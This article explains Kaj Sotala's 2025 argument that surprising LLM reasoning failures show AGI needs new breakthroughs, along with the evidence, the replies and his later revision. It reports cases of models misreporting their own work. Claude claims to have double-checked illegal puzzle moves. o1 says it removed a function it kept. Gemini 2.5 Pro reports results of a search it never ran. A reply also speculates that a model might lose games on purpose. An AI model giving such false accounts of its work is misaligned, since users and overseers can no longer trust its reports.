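# Kaj Sotala's argument that surprising LLM reasoning failures show AGI still needs breakthroughs

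## The argument over scaling in early 2025

Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) collected simple tasks that the best language models of the day got wrong. Sotala concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take new ideas as well as more of the existing ones. By AGI he meant a system that can recognise when a situation is new to it and adapt. He thought developers could easily train away each failure, but that equally odd ones would keep turning up because the models carried too little over from one task to the next.

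Sotala is a long-standing member of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk, where he writes about psychology at least as often as about AI. In December 2024 he asked the forum for the strongest arguments for "very short timelines", meaning forecasts of AGI within about five years. He wrote that most of the arguments he had seen came down to private reflection that nobody would spell out, deference to people at the AI companies, or a feeling that recent progress pointed that way. Between then and his own post on 15 April 2025, people in the field had been arguing over whether making models bigger still improved them.

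### Two kinds of scaling

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, nearly always a transformer, that learns in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and be useful. Until 2024, much of the progress came from scaling up pre-training, as Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) explained. Developers used more text, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) but kept the basic method the same. They relied on scaling laws, which Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, described as closer to empirical observations than to laws of physics. These laws describe a predictable fall in the model's error in guessing text, but a given drop in that error does not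 necessarily bring a given gain in usefulness.

The second kind of scaling reached the public in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model. Developers build such a model by training an ordinary pretrained LLM further with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model writes a long stretch of intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before giving an answer. A program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever produced correct ones. Over many rounds, the model learns to work in steps and often to go back over them. Developers can scale this approach by doing more reinforcement learning or by letting the finished model write for longer before it answers, which is called test-time compute.

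By the end of February 2025, OpenAI had released o3-mini, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released R1, and Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Kahn called the first model to combine quick answers with slower, deliberate ones. Reasoning models did far better than their predecessors at mathematics and code, the subjects in which a program can most easily check an answer.

A model generalises when it applies what it learned in training to tasks that differ from the training examples. Bigger base models had seemed to improve at nearly everything together, without developers having to choose in advance which abilities to improve. Reinforcement learning improves performance on tasks whose answers developers can mark, but whether it improved much else was an open question. Earlier models trained to follow instructions had generalised surprisingly well to requests of almost every kind.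 The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours later recalled that people in the industry hoped skill at reasoning would spread from mathematics to messier work in the same way. If it did, five years might be ample time to reach AGI. Otherwise, if bigger base models had also stopped helping much, AGI would require something that nobody yet knew how to supply.

### The reception of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, less than seven weeks before Sotala's post. The model was a fresh bet on the older kind of scaling. OpenAI (2025), in *Introducing GPT‑4.5*, called it the company's largest model yet and promised "novel capabilities" with every tenfold increase in computing power. Outsiders guessed, according to Kahn, that it had four or five trillion parameters, against perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. It cost between 15 and 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, its everyday predecessor.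 OpenAI published these scores, with o3-mini on its "high" setting:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (knowledge across languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

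GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in the table and scored nearly four times as high in mathematics. But o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, beat GPT-4.5 in mathematics, science and one of the two coding tests. On the other coding test, o3-mini scored only a third as high as GPT-4.5, so the table hardly shows that reasoning had made size irrelevant.

GPT-4.5 fell short of most people's hopes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned on release day that it "won't crush benchmarks". Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had first meant it to be GPT-5. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "a nothing burger". Eight days earlier, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) had argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. Others thought training text was running out. TechTalks' *Was GPT-4.5 a failure?* (2025) recalled a December 2024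 talk in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more."

Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, defended GPT-4.5 in the newsletter Big Technology as proof that scaling could continue, and said that a model needs knowledge before it can learn to reason about anything. Another newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, made a similar case in *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet*, describing the model as an attempt to build a stronger base for later reasoning models. On this view, a bigger base model can be fairly tested only after reasoning training, and OpenAI had not yet published that comparison for GPT-4.5. The disappointment was real evidence about base models used on their own, but much weaker evidence about the two kinds of scaling together.

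### Short timelines and the doubters

The heads of the leading companies nonetheless sounded confident. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put it three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three years. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, depicted AI taking over AI research in 2027, although 80,000 Hours noted that its writers expected a superhuman programmer about a year and a half later than the scenario did. At the start of 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a later date for strong AGI, July 2031.

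One reply to Sotala's December question explained the reasoning behind a short forecast in unusual detail. Its author was forecasting a milestone short of AGI, an AI that makes algorithmic progress in AI research go about five times faster. The author started from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks on which scores were climbing, and gave about even odds that models would max it out by the end of 2025. The author then listed what would still separate such a model from the target: longer tasks, poorer feedback, large codebases, and cost and speed. After guessing how long each gap would take to close, the author arrived at the end of 2028 as a plausible date, but admitted that these guesses relied on little data and a lot of judgement.

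Another participant disputed this point, arguing that developers tune their models to whatever they can measure, so scores on benchmarks (standard tests) rise fast. The remaining gaps, in this participant's view, are in abilities nobody has found a way to measure, and it would be rash to expect them to close as quickly. The participant used Claude 3.7 at work and thought it the better programmer on paper, but would not have trusted it to do the job for an hour.

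Most academics seem to have shared the doubt. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a March 2025 report on the future of the field, and 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 participants, 67% of them mainly academics and 19% from corporate research (AAAI, 2025). Not everyone answered every part. About 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% may be based on far fewer than 475 people. Among those who took the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic of a kind that LLMs mostly don't use.

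The survey shows that only a minority of this group believed scaling would be enough. It does not show that the majority expected a long wait, since someone can think scaling is insufficient and still expect the missing idea next year. The question also covered all current approaches, not just LLMs. In *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, said that researchers who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go and work for AI companies. A mostly academic sample will therefore lean sceptical.

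### Generality as the crux

The dispute over dates rested on a question about what LLMs had learned. A pseudonymous LessWrong author, eggsyntax (2024), had set out this question the previous summer in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*. (On LessWrong, a crux is a point on which someone's whole conclusion depends.) Eggsyntax defined general reasoning as the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, in novel situations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that the trend lines led to AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. That forecast requires that LLMs either reason generally already or start to do so with more scale or better tools. Otherwise, AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away, however steady the trends have been so far.

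The evidence was mixed. LLMs trained mostly on English had learned to translate, which eggsyntax knew of nobody having predicted, and critics who said LLMs could never do some task had often been proved wrong by the next release. Theorists had also proved that a transformer that writes out its intermediate steps can in principle reason generally, though that leaves open whether training ever produces such a reasoner. But LLMs did badly on puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks, and when researchers disguised the puzzles by replacing ordinary words with strange ones, scores fell almost to nothing, as one would expect of a system that relies on remembered examples. However, eggsyntax conceded that some of the disguised puzzles were close to gibberish for human readers too, and one scheduling benchmark used in the original case against LLMs turned out to be full of errors.

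The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had offered a less dramatic explanation of such failures. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish a 15-step task without error with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. At 99% reliability per step, the figure rises to 86%. On this account, models need ordinary gains in reliability rather than a breakthrough. But the account predicts errors scattered through a task, so it explains less well the cases where a model takes the wrong approach from the first step.

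In mid-2024 eggsyntax estimated a 65% chance, "with high uncertainty", that the then-current architecture plus tools would improve until it could do original AI research. After o1-preview did much better on the block puzzles, including the disguised ones, eggsyntax added a note that this should move people significantly towards thinking LLMs are capable of general reasoning.

### Ruthenis's bear case

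Thane Ruthenis looked at the same run of models and moved the other way. A bear, in the language of the stock market, is someone who expects prices to fall, and Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, argued in early March that no known line of progress would reach AGI. Models would keep improving, but along dimensions that had less and less to do with being generally smarter. Ruthenis pictured their competence as a scatter of separate points, each a problem whose solution was in the training data, with a little territory around it. A model could therefore do one task and fail at a near-identical one that any person capable of the first would manage. (Sotala would borrow a related idea, that LLMs fill in stored "templates".) The post committed itself to a good many predictions:

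- GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and the pattern would continue through GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.
- Reinforcement learning would not generalise meaningfully beyond domains where answers are easy to verify. It would produce reliable tools for fixed tasks, and these would fail outside them.
- FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would probably fall by the end of 2025, though it might hold out for years. Longer chains of thought would probably not "solve" mathematics as a whole.
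- Reports of AI systems making discoveries on their own would prove misleading or cherry-picked.
- By the 2030s LLMs would be in heavy use across the economy as tools, without having become AGI or broadly capable autonomous agents.

Ruthenis expected AGI to come from a different approach, possibly only a slight change to the LLM design, in 5 to 15 years "at a rough guess". Ruthenis was bearish only about LLMs, and expected AGI to kill everyone within a year of arriving.

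Some of these predictions are easier to prove wrong than others. The one about FrontierMath has a date, but the one about overhyped discoveries is hard to disprove because a reader who wants to find a reported discovery overhyped usually can. Ruthenis acknowledged that if mathematics were solved, the rest of the forecast might no longer hold. Ruthenis also admitted to having slightly underestimated GPT-4.5, and looked to the rest of 2025 to settle the matter.

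Sotala called the bear case the most plausible near-term prediction. He granted that recent models made fewer of the mistakes that bothered him, and wrote that he might have expected scaling to remove the rest if it had kept producing improvements. GPT-4.5 was his main reason for thinking scaling would not remove them. He called this a crux, and said that if scaling again improved generalisation at its old rate, he would take more seriously the idea that it could lead to AGI.

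## The failures Sotala reported in April 2025 and what he inferred

Most of the evidence in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* came from Sotala's own use of chatbots for coaching, programming and writing stories, and he quoted the rest from other people. He ran no controlled experiment, and for his own examples he did not record how many times he tried a task or how often a model got it right. His longest example was a sliding puzzle, which readers can check.

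### The sliding puzzle

Six named pieces sit on a 3×3 grid with three empty squares. A move slides one piece up, down, left or right into an empty square beside it. Sotala asked for the smallest number of moves needed to get from the starting arrangement to the target.

```
START                        TARGET
Sun     Leaf     (empty)     Snake    Star     Flower
Bell    Snake    Star        (empty)  Sun      (empty)
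(empty) Flower   (empty)     Leaf     (empty)  Bell
```

The answer is 15. Counting along rows and columns, Sun, Snake and Star each start two squares from their targets, and Leaf, Bell and Flower each start three squares from theirs. The distances add up to 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 15. A move shifts one piece by one square, so it reduces the total by at most one, and every solution needs at least 15 moves.

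A commenter worked through the puzzle in plain text and, after several mistakes, found a solution of that length: Bell down, Snake left, Flower right, Star up, Flower up, Bell right twice, Leaf down twice, Leaf left, Sun right, Sun down, Star left, Flower up, Snake up. Every move is legal, and no piece moves away from its target.

Sotala gave versions of this puzzle to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model. All of them made illegal moves. On its seventh move, Claude moved Snake "left" into a square that Flower occupied, but also described the move as "to position 6", where Snake already was. In Claude's next diagram, Snake had vanished. Snake then moved "up" and reappeared in its old place, but Star was missing. When Star came back, Snake vanished again. Claude stated several times in its chain of thought that it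 had double-checked the solution. When Sotala asked what was going on in move 7, Claude corrected the remark about position 6 but kept the illegal move.

The other four models each moved a piece diagonally at least once. All four acknowledged the error when Sotala pointed it out, but Grok 3 did not attempt a new solution. GPT-4.5 gave the minimum as 30 moves and described its answer as "carefully reasoned and optimized", without supporting either claim. For the grid above, 30 moves is too long, and no solution can have exactly that length. Each legal move changes the total distance by one, so getting from 15 to 0 always takes an odd number of moves.

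Sotala then described the puzzle to Claude in general terms and asked how one would find a shortest solution, and Claude named a suitable algorithm. When he supplied the grids in his next message, Claude wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution. The search is easy for a computer because six pieces can be arranged on nine squares in only 60,480 ways. Claude evidently knew a method that works but had not used it when Sotala simply asked for the answer, a kind of failure he had often seen in LLMs. However, the program kept track of the pieces, so its success doesn't show that Claude could do so unaided.

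### Coaching, tic-tac-toe and code

Sotala wrote a system prompt (standing instructions for a whole conversation) for coaching that told Claude to ask exactly one question at a time and keep each reply to one paragraph. Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7 kept breaking both rules, and so did 3.7 with extended thinking. Every version of GPT he had tried, up to GPT-4o, also failed to stick to one question, even when the prompt told it to stop writing after a question mark. GPT-4.5 seemed to comply in one brief test. He had not tried OpenAI's reasoning models.

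The tic-tac-toe example came from another LessWrong user, RohanS, in *RohanS's Shortform*. RohanS beat o1 repeatedly within one conversation with the same strategy, a fork, which creates two threats when the opponent can block only one. When RohanS urged it to try something new, o1 played moves that looked random or that mirrored moves it had already lost with. In the last game, RohanS set up another fork and o1 conceded, even though it was one move from winning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, did much the same in a shorter trial.

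Replies to RohanS offered explanations other than an inability to learn. A conversation full of losses might lead a model to continue the pattern, or a model trained to please people might lose on purpose. When one person told the model to play optimally, it lost a game and then drew one, but the draw became another loss when the model regenerated its reply. RohanS wrote that RohanS's own result wasn't "necessarily overwhelming evidence of anything".

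As a coding example, Sotala described how Claude Sonnet 3.6 repeatedly claimed to have found a bug but returned code that still contained it. This happened with Python scripts of a few hundred lines or less that the model had written itself, and Sotala found the bug in ten minutes once he looked. He also quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had asked o1 to remove an outdated function called ChatCompletion. Twice, o1 said it had avoided the function but returned code that still used it. When pressed, it suggested a replacement that did not exist.

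Part of this was due to outdated training data. In *O1-preview understands only outdated OpenAI API?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, another user got the same outdated function from o1-preview, which gave October 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. Goertzel allowed for this, but complained that o1 misdescribed its own code, which a lack of recent training data does not explain.

Sotala also quoted people who kept private tests that every model so far had failed. The only scores in the post come from one of them, who had written ten logic puzzles. DeepSeek's model solved two, and o3-mini on its high setting solved three.

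### Errors in fiction

Sotala thought the failures in fiction pointed to "something particularly interesting". All were Claude's, though he did not give the versions:

- He asked for a character aged two or three, after first discussing with Claude how such a child thinks. The child came out too reflective. In a fresh conversation, Claude judged the same character to be somewhere between four and seven, depending on the scene. Told to rewrite the passage for the right age, it did so without trouble.
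- Two agents of a fictional federal agency with police powers had to investigate a haunted hospital. Claude suggested that they pose as health and safety inspectors, although they could simply have used their own authority.
- A character left an item in her jacket and the jacket in a closet. Later in the scene she touched the item in her pocket.
- On a planet where most people were centuries old, Claude credited a character in her teens or early twenties with "decades" of experience, about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) after the story had given her age.

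The hospital is the weakest of these examples. As one commenter noted, real agencies sometimes pose as other agencies, and some of the hospital's staff were possessed, which seems a fair reason for a disguise. The jacket and the young character plainly contradict the text. The toddler example is more informative, because Claude made the mistake even though it could recognise and repair it.

Sotala also considered sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to want, to be partly a failure of reasoning. He argued that if a model understands a subject so poorly that it can explain any outcome equally well, it has only the user's wishes to guide its answer.

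### The inference

Sotala's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The models fail at tasks that their other abilities would lead people to expect them to manage. A child in elementary school could do many of these tasks.
2. None of the tasks is impossible for an LLM. A little training on any one of them would fix it.
3. The models must already have trained on a great many similar tasks.
4. That training did not carry over, so what the models lack is the ability to generalise, and not this or that skill.
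5. An AGI has to cope with situations unlike those it trained on. If existing training does not stretch to tasks this simple, it probably won't stretch to real novelty.

Sotala concluded that approaches based on LLMs, or on transformers more generally, will not produce AGI "without some new breakthroughs". The narrated edition of *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* lacks that phrase and keeps a blunter wording. In the comments he was milder still, writing that if transformers do reach AGI, he expects it to take "at least a few breakthroughs more".

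The second step sets Sotala apart from critics who declare that LLMs will never do a particular task. The argument depends most on the fourth, which infers a common cause. Losing track of pieces on a grid, ignoring a rule about questions and misreporting an edit could have three separate causes, each with its own remedy. Sotala himself sorted the failures into several kinds. Sometimes a model applied a stock pattern that did not suit the case, sometimes it did not know which pattern to apply or had none, and sometimes its spatial reasoning failed.

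### Templates

Sotala explained the stock patterns with an idea from Thane Ruthenis, whose *A Bear Case* attributed the apparent progress of LLM agents to "bigger sets of templates". Ruthenis argued that a person facing a problem builds a detailed model of it, whereas an LLM retrieves the most similar problem it has stored, fills in some details and solves that one instead. He compared the person's method to colouring in an irregular shape with a pencil, and the LLM's to covering the shape with ready-made paper cutouts. Enough cutouts can match the shape as closely as anyone likes, but the number needed becomes unmanageable as shapes get more complicated.

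The coaching failure fits this well. In most written conversations of this sort, the coach asks several questions at a time, and the model follows that template despite being told not to. With the toddler, the usual way of writing a child's thoughts in fiction suits an older child, so Claude wrote an older child. "Rewrite this for a younger child" is a different request that triggers a different template, which would explain why Claude could then fix its mistake.

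The account explains the sliding puzzle failure less well, since no stock pattern has pieces vanishing from a board. It is also too easy to apply after the fact, because any result can be explained by saying that the model used the right or wrong template. Claude did attribute the health inspector failure to "classic 'undercover' tropes", but Sotala acknowledged that a model's explanations of its own behaviour don't really mean anything. To test the account, researchers would need to know what the model was trained on and then change the problem slightly.

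Sotala cited one, though he had read only the abstract. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". Then Ann must be a knight and Bob a knave. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", the answer reverses. A solver who relies on having memorised the first puzzle will get the second wrong, even though it is no harder to solve by reasoning.

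The researchers trained two fairly small models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size and then altered the puzzles in ways like this. GPT-4o-mini got nearly all of its training puzzles right. They measured memorisation as the share of puzzles that a model solved in the original form but not consistently after a small change. That share was around half for the training puzzles with eight characters. When they swapped the definitions, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero, possibly because the models went on treating knights as honest. These results are very close to what the template account would predict, and they support it better than anything in Sotala's post.

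But training on puzzles of one size also usually improved the models' results on other sizes. GPT-4o-mini could solve almost none of the eight-character puzzles at first, but after training on 10,000 of them with only the final answers supplied, it solved 52% of new ones. The models memorised and learned to reason at the same time, so evidence that a model memorises is not evidence that it can't generalise. Without any of this training, o1 solved 86% of the eight-character puzzles, while the best of the other models tested without it solved 11%. Sotala took from the abstract that LLMs are oddly fragile and that newer ones are less so, which is a fair reading, but the results don't establish the stronger claim in his fourth step.

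### Whether later success would be "zero evidence"

Sotala wrote that if future models passed all his tests, this would "provide zero evidence of their ability to reach AGI", because AI companies might have read the post and trained their models to avoid these failures. That is a good reason to discount such a result, but not to disregard it completely.

*Absence of Evidence* gives the usual Bayesian definition: an observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. It follows that if failing a test is evidence for a hypothesis, passing the same test has to be evidence against it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, called the general rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Averaged over the possible results, weighted by how likely each is, a person's belief after a test must equal the belief before it:

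P(H) = P(H | fail) × P(fail) + P(H | pass) × P(pass)

Let H be the hypothesis that present LLMs generalise too poorly to reach AGI without a breakthrough, and suppose someone gives it a 50% chance. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the reasoning works:

| Test | Chance of failing if H is true | Chance of failing if H is false | Belief in H after a failure | Belief in H after a pass |
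|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| The same task once published, with a 90% chance that developers have trained it away | 8% | 4% | 67% | 49% |
| New task of a kind that models seldom fail | 10% | 2% | 83% | 48% |

In the first row, belief after a pass is (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%. The model fails 60% of the time overall, so the average belief after the test is 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25% = 50%, as the rule requires.

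The second row shows Sotala's case. Models trained after he published the test may have learned from his post, so a pass by one of them shifts belief by only one percentage point, and he was nearly right to ignore it. But a model whose training ended before 15 April 2025 could not have learned from the post, so its success would count in full. Some of the retests in the following days used such models.

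The third row may be closer to how he was thinking. LLMs succeed at most simple things, so a strange failure is strong evidence for H and a single success is only weak evidence against it. Even so, on these numbers, thirty independent passes in a row would lower belief in H from 50% to about 7%. Someone who tried 200 such tasks would expect about four failures even if H were false. A list of failures is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts, which Sotala did not record.

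Tests that developers have not seen remain informative, and other people were already using them. Two days after Sotala's post, *Question the Premise* (2025) described a secret test devised by the journalist Kelsey Piper. Piper showed models a complicated chess position and asked for the checkmate in one move, though there was none. She revealed the test only after OpenAI's o4-mini-high became the first model to pass, so publication cannot explain the result. The person who wrote the ten logic puzzles also treated success as evidence. They had expected LLMs to be bad at such problems indefinitely, but after DeepSeek's two correct answers they thought it significantly more likely that LLMs could scale to AGI, though still less likely than not.

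Some benchmarks work the same way. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game that Epoch does not name, so that nobody can prepare a model for it. For *TTT-Bench*, Mishra, Liu and colleagues (2025) invented new games in the style of tic-tac-toe, a more systematic version of what RohanS tried.

### The prediction and the crux

Sotala predicted that models would "continue getting increasingly impressive scores" on benchmarks, and on mathematics, programming and logic tasks for which developers can generate and check many examples automatically. He also predicted that they would not produce "much in the way of novel results" or generalise beyond those areas. In the comments he added that LLMs trained on the tasks he listed would still show "puzzling deficiencies in other important tasks" that nobody had explicitly trained them to do.

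He gave no date or threshold. Few people on either side would have disputed that scores would rise, so the prediction is risky only in its other claims. Words like "much", "puzzling" and "important" are open to interpretation, and someone who looks for odd failures will probably find a few in any system. The clause about novel results is the easiest to prove wrong. As worded, it covers mathematics too, so a run of important new theorems from LLMs would count against him even though answers in mathematics can be checked.

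Sotala also found it implausible that LLMs would reach superhuman intelligence after just a few more years of progress, though he allowed that a breakthrough could come at any time. He was about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, but soon cut that figure sharply. He argued that a longer chain of thought does not help if it starts in the wrong direction or contains illegal steps. Claude, for example, had "double-checked" its sliding puzzle several times without catching the errors.

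Sotala's crux was whether scaling would get "back on track on producing improved generalization" at its former rate. The only way to find out is to test models on tasks they have not trained on. His "zero evidence" can therefore apply only to the tasks he had published, and by his own crux, success on new tasks would have to count as a reason to change his mind.

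## Replies from April to August 2025 and Sotala's revision

Sotala's main reason for doubting that scaling would remove the failures was that GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment. A commenter on *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* replied that GPT-4.5 was a poor model to judge by, since it had no reasoning training. The exchange that followed led Sotala to change an estimate in his post.

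### Longer reasoning as a remedy

The commenter compared the failures to optical illusions. Two equal lines can look unequal to someone who reasons well about geometry, and certain texts might mislead an LLM in a similar way. The LLM failures seem baffling because people are familiar with visual illusions but not with the LLM equivalents. People also get a lifetime of feedback on their mistakes, on top of whatever evolution has given them. The commenter thought an LLM could plausibly get the relevant feedback only during long reasoning training. A severe failure could therefore have no deep cause.

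The commenter thought this training could go much further. Chains of thought had not yet exceeded 30,000 to 70,000 tokens, and the commenter expected the method to keep working up to about a million, a roughly twentyfold increase like the earlier one from 2,000 to 40,000. The commenter also thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only reasoning model that seemed to combine good reasoning training with a base model of the largest current size, and that most companies were still installing the chips they needed to go further.

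The commenter's crux was whether Sotala's observations would "survive late 2025", or perhaps the first half of 2026, since million-token reasoning might take that long. The commenter did not say what would count as surviving. Sotala expected developers to fix the failures on his list, so the fair test of his claim is whether new failures of the same kind keep appearing.

Sotala resisted at first, saying that an illusion suggested a "weird edge case", whereas these failures seemed to be "at the core of the way LLMs reason". He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this, only a strong intuition from using the models a lot. He also pointed out that reasoning models did best at mathematics, code and logic, and that turning on extended thinking had made no clear difference to the fiction Claude wrote. He expected reasoning models to eventually master puzzles like his without necessarily getting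 much better at anything else.

Then he tried assuming the opposite and asked how reasoning training could help. A model used for coaching could learn to check its draft against each instruction in its system prompt. A model writing a toddler character could ask itself whether the child's behaviour was realistic, given what the conversation had already established. Sotala realised that a model might catch most of the failures in his examples by asking itself whether anything it had written seemed unrealistic or strange, or contradicted something established earlier. In a long conversation, several copies of the check could run in parallel on different parts of the text. Training the base model on the corrected results could then teach it to get such things right the first time.

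Sotala concluded that nearly all of the failures might be "solvable with longer reasoning scaling after all". He edited the post to lower his confidence from 70% to "30% at most" that reasoning models would not change his argument.

### How much of the argument the revision removes

The edit is a single note near the end of the post, and Sotala kept the title, but it weakens his argument considerably. He had inferred that AGI needs a breakthrough because he thought that neither bigger base models nor reasoning training would fix the failures. After the edit, he thought it more likely than not that an existing method would change this. His observations stand, and his diagnosis that the models of April 2025 generalised badly may stand too. But by his own estimate, the failures he listed are no longer strong evidence that fixing them requires a new idea.

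Sotala kept his remark that reasoning models would mostly make progress where answers are easy to test. His remedy has this limitation too, because no simple program can grade how realistic a fictional toddler is. It also works only when a model recognises its mistake once asked. Claude did so with the toddler and the health inspectors but not, at first, with the illegal move in the sliding puzzle.

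Sotala changed his mind because of a thought experiment, and the thread had little evidence on whether reasoning training improves writing. One commenter noted that DeepSeek R1 led a creative-writing leaderboard judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another found an early version of R1 "extremely hard to guide" when writing a story with it. The model had a character with anger issues break or damage something in every reply.

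### The retests

Readers repeated several of the tests and tried a few games of chess. Nobody reported a success rate, so these results are as informal as Sotala's.

| Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Sliding puzzle | Solved it by writing and running a search program |
| o3 | Sliding puzzle | Solved it by writing a search program |
| o4-mini-high | Sliding puzzle | Solved it, probably with a program |
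| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sliding puzzle | Described the right algorithm, did not run it, answered 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini-high | Tic-tac-toe | Played well |
| o4-mini-high | Chess | Allowed checkmate within the first 6 moves |
| o3 | Chess | Allowed checkmate after 16 moves |
| GPT-4o | Chess | Played 24 fairly good moves, then lost track of the board |
| Claude Opus 4 | Checking a ten-sentence limit | Reported messages of fewer than ten sentences as too long |
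| GPT-5 | Tic-tac-toe | Lost to the usual fork |
| GPT-5 with thinking | Tic-tac-toe | Blocked the first fork and won |

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the day after Sotala's post, and o1 was older, so none of the three could have learned the puzzle from him. At least two of them used breadth-first search without a hint, which Claude had not done. This algorithm checks every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on until it finds a shortest solution.

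Their success shows less about whether an LLM can keep track of six pieces without a program. When the person testing o4-mini-high asked it to prove that 15 moves was the minimum, it cited its search and missed the short proof by adding up the distances. One commenter in the thread replied that any method that gives the right result counts. That seems right for judging how useful a model is, but an AGI would also meet problems that no short program can solve.

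Gemini 2.5 Pro described breadth-first search in detail and then gave 23 moves as the result of running it, though it had not run the search. It also gave the number of positions reachable in one move as five, when there are six. At chess, the newer reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o, though each model apparently played only one game. The person who played them had expected the reasoning models to do better, and took the games as a sign that progress was less straightforward than it looked.

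The tic-tac-toe results from August 2025 fit the illusion theory better. Four months after Sotala published the example of o1 losing to a fork, GPT-5 lost to the same kind of fork, so OpenAI had evidently not trained that failure away. The version that reasons before answering blocked the first fork, and the tester lost after setting up a second one instead of playing for a draw. That version also won on a 4×4×4 board, but it moved first, and the first player can force a win in that game.

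Claude Opus 4's mistake bears most directly on Sotala's revision. His remedy was for a model to check a draft against each of its instructions, and Claude Opus 4 failed at this kind of check. A commenter gave it transcripts of coaching sessions and asked whether the coach had kept each message to at most ten sentences. It repeatedly listed messages of three or four sentences as violations. In one report, it said both that the coach had consistently broken the limit and that he or she had never come close to it.

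### Whether people do any better

Several replies questioned whether the failures set LLMs apart from people. The commenter who solved the sliding puzzle in plain text made some similar mistakes, such as trying to move Star into a square that Leaf occupied and forgetting having moved Star, and at one point seemed to have confused the current grid with the target. People usually erase slips like these, so a model's chain of thought looks worse than a finished human answer. Another reader noted that even this comparison favoured the human, who could see the grid in two dimensions, while an LLM receives it as one line of symbols, including the line breaks. But the commenter who solved the puzzle caught the slips and ended with a correct answer, while Claude's illegal move was in the answer it gave Sotala.

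Another commenter doubted that an average person could solve the puzzle, since it takes some mathematical experience to know that a solution is the shortest. Someone replied that this was true, but that nobody needs mathematics to see that a move is illegal once someone draws attention to the move. The models did fairly well by that standard, since all five eventually acknowledged making an illegal move, although Claude needed a second prompt.

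One commenter argued that people find the puzzle easy because they have spent thousands of hours among objects that move step by step and cannot occupy the same place. An LLM has seen far less of this in text drawings of grids. The puzzle, like any test set in two-dimensional space, might therefore measure how well a model has absorbed basic facts about space rather than how general its abilities are.

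This objection applies to the puzzle, tic-tac-toe and the jacket left in the closet, but not to the coaching rules or the outdated function in Goertzel's code. The commenter asked for clear failures in mathematics or logic that did not involve space. Another commenter recommended PlatinumBench, a collection of hundreds of fairly easy, hand-checked problems on which the best models still made mistakes. But the example this second commenter quoted was spatial. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reasoned that someone has to move potatoes first to get to the flour on top of them.

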